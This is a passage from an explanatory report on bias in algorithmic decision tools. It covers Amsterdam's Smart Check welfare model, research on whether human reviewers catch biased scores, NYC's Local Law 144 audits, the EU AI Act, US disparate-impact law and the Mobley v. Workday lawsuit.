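To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The developer gives a weight of 1.25 to those 40 Western applicants and to the 40 non-Western applicants who did not need investigating, and 0.83 to everyone else. The weighted share of applicants who needed investigating is now 50% in both groups, so the model is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of an error.

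On the pre-pilot data, the correction nearly closed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the correction widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The conflict between measures described earlier rules out closing every gap at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

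### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table shows which group was more often wrongly flagged at each stage:

| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model, old data | Corrected model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Nearly equal | Dutch |

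The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a disparity the city had not checked for. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, gives a different account. According to its summary of the final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

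The sources also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two. The Algorithm Register describes staff checking the applications that the model had flagged, which can't show whom caseworkers would have flagged on their own. If staff did no other check, the city could compare the pilot only with earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different.

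The pilot may also have been too small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (z = 1.4). If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation (z = 2.8).

In an October 2023 letter, Amsterdam's executive acknowledged the risk of bias but opposed a ban on algorithms (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The next month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

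Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No trial can meet that condition, however large, and the caseworkers didn't meet it either. If the city had set a limit on the acceptable gap and worked out how many applicants it needed to measure it, it would have had a test that the model could pass or fail.

### Why the bias changed direction

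A correction fitted to old records removes the gap in those records. Suppose blameless non-Dutch applicants score 0.10 higher than blameless Dutch applicants in the old data, and the correction subtracts 0.10 from every non-Dutch applicant's score. If the gap among new applicants is only 0.04, blameless non-Dutch applicants will now score 0.06 lower than blameless Dutch applicants, and the model will wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

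The city trained the model only on people it had investigated, so selective labels could have made the gap in the old data too large. If caseworkers flagged Dutch applicants and women on weaker grounds, both groups would have looked safer in the records than they were. This explanation fits the finding that the first model's bias was the reverse of the caseworkers', but nobody has tested it.

The city reweighted the data only by nationality, so overshooting doesn't directly explain why the bias against men became a bias against women. The reweighting may have changed how the model used features that also differ between men and women. The applicants may also have changed, or the shift may be partly due to chance.

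The cut-off is a further possible cause. More than half of the training cases counted as investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If odds are the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite, a score can be adjusted for this difference:

real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds among real applicants ÷ odds in the training data)

For a score of 0.56, a training rate of 50% and a real rate of 7%, the real odds of an error are 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, which is a chance of about 9%. An applicant would need a score of 0.93 for that chance to reach 50%. The true error rate may not be 7%, but the example shows how a cut-off of 0.56 could flag far too many people. Lighthouse Reports think the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, though they found the reversed bias harder to explain. A new cut-off would also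 have changed the gaps between groups, so the city would have had to measure them again.

### Whether a human reviewer catches a biased score

Amsterdam did not let the model reject anyone. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated if necessary, and a third made the final decision. The city also planned training against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. In hiring, only 21% of companies in a 2024 survey said they rejected applicants without human review.

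Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well such reviewers resist a biased recommendation. They recruited 528 people online, who completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each task, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, included to disguise the study's purpose. Candidates' names and their memberships in student or heritage groups indicated their race.

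Participants saw no recommendation, a neutral one, or one from a simulated AI that favoured one race. In the moderate version, the researchers based the bias on tests of real language models. For high-status jobs, for example, the AI favoured White over Black candidates 83.5% of the time. In the severe version, the AI always favoured the same race.

People chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendation or a neutral one. When the recommendations were biased toward either group, people chose the favored candidates up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. The recommendations sometimes influenced even people who thought they were poor or unimportant. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links two ideas, such as a race and high status. Taking the test made them 13% more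 likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes for the job.

The experiment's design made it easy to follow the AI's recommendations. There were three places and four equally good candidates, so participants who ignored the unqualified man had to choose two from one group and one from the other. Following the AI settled that choice without requiring them to reject a better candidate. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers won't correct a bias among similar candidates, but it doesn't show that they would pass over someone clearly better. The participants also weren't necessarily recruiters, and their decisions didn't affect anyone's job.

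Later evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where Kaya works. Recruiters there could look through a list of candidates recommended by software before searching the database themselves, or skip the list. The table shows women's impact ratio relative to men:

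| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if it had contacted its top candidates | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates taken from it | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters: candidates found in later searches | 0.876 |
| The same recruiters: all candidates | 0.854 |

The recruiters corrected some of the software's bias when they chose from its list. Kaya and Bogers's suggestion that seeing the list made their later searches fairer is less certain. Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the jobs for which they used it may have differed from the others. The ratios also compare women and men among all available CVs, not among people qualified for each job.

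The Danish recruiters couldn't see names or photographs, typically looked at dozens of CVs for each vacancy, and could search for other candidates. The American participants had five candidates and four minutes. These differences may explain why one group corrected the software and the other copied it. Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, apparently because they relied less on it.

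An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch errors. It can test the reviewers during a trial by deliberately giving some cases the wrong score and counting how many of those scores they overturn, as long as it corrects any wrong decisions before they affect anyone.

### What a trial should decide

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told Pulitzer Center that stopping was itself a decision in favour of the existing process. Jiahao Chen, who advises organisations on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. On this view, a trial should compare the tool with current practice, and the city should use the tool if it is fairer and more accurate.

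The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had objected to the use of age, which the developers then removed. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also thought the city had not shown that the tool was necessary. He warned that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole might leave a bias against migrant women.

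Comparing the model with caseworkers is the right way to choose between them, but the city had other options. It could have trained the caseworkers, investigated fewer people, or built a tool, as de Zwart suggested, to find people who don't claim benefits they are entitled to. A fairness score can also hide an increase in total harm. Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 50 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women, while a model wrongly investigates 150 of each. The model treats the sexes equally, but it nearly triples needless investigations, from 110 to 300. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, likewise argue that such a score is not enough.

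The order of events in Amsterdam made the council's question harder to raise. The city completed data-protection and human-rights assessments, but its elected councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, when officials were ready to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt officials were informing the councillors rather than asking them. By then the city had spent years on the model, and the pilot could only show how well that model worked.

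Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. So the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the caseworkers' bias was a reason to automate the work. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025.

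## What the law requires and how it is enforced

Amsterdam tested Smart Check because it chose to, whereas employers published pymetrics's ratios because a New York City law obliged them to. Few of the checks described so far are compulsory anywhere, and the main rules differ in what they demand and of whom:

| Rule | Before use | Who must act | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
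| New York City's Local Law 144 | Independent audit of results by race and sex, and notice to applicants | Employers and employment agencies | Impact ratios | In force since 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | Checks on data and bias, a technical file, and human oversight | Mainly developers | A database entry, with exceptions | Main duties start in December 2027 |
| US federal employment law | No audit, but an employer may have to defend unequal results | Employers, and possibly vendors | Whatever emerges in court | In force, with little federal enforcement on unequal results |
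| California's employment rules | No audit, but evidence of testing counts in a lawsuit | Employers and companies acting for them | Whatever emerges in court | In force since October 2025 |

### New York City's annual audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use software to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the software for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

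If the software recommends or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. If it gives scores, the auditor instead uses:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median for all applicants ÷ all people in the group

Using the median avoids having to know the employer's cut-off, but it can also misstate the cut-off's effect. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the impact ratio was 0.82 at a cut-off of 50 and 0.42 at a cut-off of 70. If the groups are the same size, the overall median is 57.5, and about 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above it. The published ratio is therefore 0.67 whichever cut-off the employer uses.

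The city's rules also let several employers share one audit based on their combined data. An employer can rely on a shared audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling data can hide large gaps in particular jobs, as the pymetrics study found.

The summary that BABL AI prepared for pymetrics in 2023 gives a ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants across all the employers in the audit, and the number of applicants with no recorded race or sex. It doesn't give ratios for individual employers or jobs, or any evidence that people who do well in the games do well at work. The word "PASS" doesn't mean that the tool met a legal standard of fairness, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that employers don't have to act on an audit's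 results, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Many applicants find no summary. *Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. The law applies only to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city considers this test met if the software's output is the only factor in the decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions.

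Employers decide for themselves whether this definition applies to them. A company whose recruiters glance at every application can say that the score is only one factor among several, even if the recruiters nearly always follow it. The experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues showed that a recommendation can influence even people who consider it unimportant.

The city has done little to check these decisions. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the department had found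 one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day can't deter an employer who doesn't expect to be caught.

The city promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Separately, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

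### Europe's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to do most of the compliance work before anyone sells or uses a tool. Its high-risk category includes most software that screens job applicants, decides admission to education, marks exams or decides who gets public benefits, as well as some tools that predict reoffending.

The developer must document its design choices, where the data came from, and what it assumes the data measure. A company that used medical costs to find sick patients would have to write down that it was treating cost as a measure of need. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the developer must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure bias or how large a gap between groups is allowed, so Northpointe and ProPublica could each have defended their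 own measure under it.

Developers must give the technical file to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it. The tool's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. The employer or public authority using the tool must assign trained people with enough authority to oversee it. Public authorities must also assess the effects on people's rights before they first use most high-risk tools. Developers of most assessment tools check their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to examine the tool before its release. The threat of a later fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover is meant to make them do this honestly.

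Developers may need information about race, health or religion to compare groups, but European privacy law restricts its use. Many of the audits described earlier faced this problem. The AI Act lets developers use such information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. They must limit access to the information and delete it afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments extended this permission to further bias-detection work. Developers may still lack the data, because applicants can decline to state their race.

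These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for tools in the listed fields, including hiring, education and benefits, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Software that forms part of certain regulated products has until 2028. The Act still bases duties on risk, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. European privacy and equality law already applies, but until December 2027 a developer can sell a hiring tool in the EU without the Act's bias checks or technical file.

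### Washington's retreat from adverse impact

American employment law imposes no general duty to audit a tool before use. It has instead relied on the threat of lawsuits over *disparate impact*, or liability for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, because both requirements excluded more Black applicants and neither was significantly related to job performance.

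Under the procedure Congress set out in 1991, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that causes less of a disparity.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had earlier supported a job applicant's case against the software company Workday, citing its own guidance on adverse impact in AI hiring tools. It later deleted that guidance.

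The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026 with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion for the EEOC's chair. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines, including those behind the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to what the employer probably intended. It would let an employer defend a practice by showing that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests are related to the job. Under that standard, a vendor could probably defend its scores even if they predicted performance only weakly.

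The opinion also contains a serious argument against adverse-impact testing itself. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to adjust its hiring until the results seem unlikely to prompt one, which means making decisions because of race. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Office says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who picks the model with the smallest racial gap may be breaking the law. Black, Koepke and colleagues argued the opposite, that comparing models does not involve making a decision about any individual because of race.

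*Ricci* doesn't settle the question in the Justice Department's favour. New Haven threw out test results that identifiable people had already earned, without strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a lawsuit. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares models before scoring any applicants is in a better legal position than New Haven was, though one who changes a model only to equalise selection rates has a weaker case.

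The DOJ opinion binds only the EEOC and changes neither the statute nor any court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. People can still bring their own disparate-impact suits, according to Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops may not notice a gap for which applicants can sue, but continuing to test creates a record that the employer considered race.

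### The states

State law has become more important as federal agencies withdraw. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. This helps applicants who can prove discrimination, but it doesn't provide the evidence they need to do so.

California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, so a rejected applicant who sues can request it. The state's rules also make evidence of bias testing, or its absence, relevant to a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test even though the rules don't directly order them to. From January 2027, California privacy rules will also require many businesses to tell people before using software in place of human judgement for significant decisions,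 such as hiring.

Colorado passed a more ambitious AI law in 2024. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk tools to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required many users to carry out yearly impact assessments. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the state kept working on revisions. Employers in Colorado should therefore check the current statute rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

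### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of a vendor's liability is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed against Workday in February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and that every employer rejected him. HR Dive reports that he inferred software had made some of the rejections because they came almost immediately or in the middle of the night. Other plaintiffs have since joined, and the claims now cover race, sex, age and disability.

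Workday doesn't employ these applicants, so the court first had to decide whether they could sue it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but let the plaintiffs argue that it acted as the employers' agent (Seyfarth, *Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). The reasoning is that a company that takes over part of an employer's traditional role in hiring also takes on responsibility for it. The plaintiffs say Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others, which goes beyond mechanically applying an employer's criteria.

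The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes two of the tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday Assessment Connector allegedly learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer like them. The complaint links the connector to pymetrics and objects to models trained only on current staff. Workday's lawyers replied that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

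That order, from May 2025, let the plaintiffs notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Lin reasoned that the applicants all share the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants, even if their qualifications differ. More than 15,000 people have joined.

In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law. She also dismissed a disability claim from a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint hadn't explained how the software could have detected either condition. The plaintiff revised the claim to say that a tool could detect signs such as medical leave or employment gaps that fit a course of treatment, and Lin let it proceed in June.

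The June ruling also allowed claims under California law from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early.

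None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates. At these stages, a judge mostly considers whether the allegations, if true, would make a valid claim. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the tools scored them, that the tools disadvantaged the groups in question, and that this affected employers' decisions. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, and so may reproduce old biases. This is unproved too, and Workday disputes it, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Lin has already rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

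Mobley's rejections are weak evidence of bias on their own. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that employers using the platform received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If people each sent 100 applications with that chance of an offer, about 4 in 10,000 would get none. But at a 2% chance per application, 13% would get none. People with long runs of rejections are also the most likely to sue.

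On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group into individual cases and to refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday says its customers decide whom to reject and whether to switch on each feature, and that there is no evidence that the AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

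If that is right, it is a serious weakness in the age claim, since nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over 40 without knowing which applicants are over 40. Workday also says, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications fail anyway. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 5% to 3%, failures would rise only from 95 to 97 in every 100 applications, and a list of one person's rejections would look much the same. A useful comparison would need interview rates for older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

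### Whether audits should be compulsory

The Workday case is a good argument for compulsory audits. After almost four years of litigation, the two sides still dispute whether the software scored most of the people in the age claim. An employer or vendor could have recorded who was scored, and the results by age, as the tool ran. Voluntary checks are an unreliable substitute, since pymetrics tested every model and still had large gaps in some jobs.

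Most of the evidence against compulsory audits comes from the same city. Few employers there publish their audits, the authorities rarely notice violations, and a pooled ratio can reassure applicants about a tool that disadvantages them. Sellers (2026) warns employers in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a tool can pass such an audit and still expose them to lawsuits. A legislature could fix much of this by requiring results for each job, requiring a signed explanation from any employer that considers itself exempt, and letting the enforcing agency inspect the software's logs.

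Other objections would remain after those changes. Employers who must publish unflattering ratios have a reason to stop asking applicants about race, or to describe the software as a minor factor in their decisions. The Justice Department's objection would grow stronger if a law set a minimum ratio, because employers would then have to reach a number. New York's law requires only disclosure, which is easier to defend but lets a company publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool. The available evidence doesn't show whether the law has made any tool fairer.

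Separate results for each job would also be unreliable at small companies, where chance alone could make a fair employer look biased or hide an unfair employer's bias. A legislature could require job-by-job ratios only from employers with thousands of applicants, and require vendors to run paired tests and report the results to their smaller customers.
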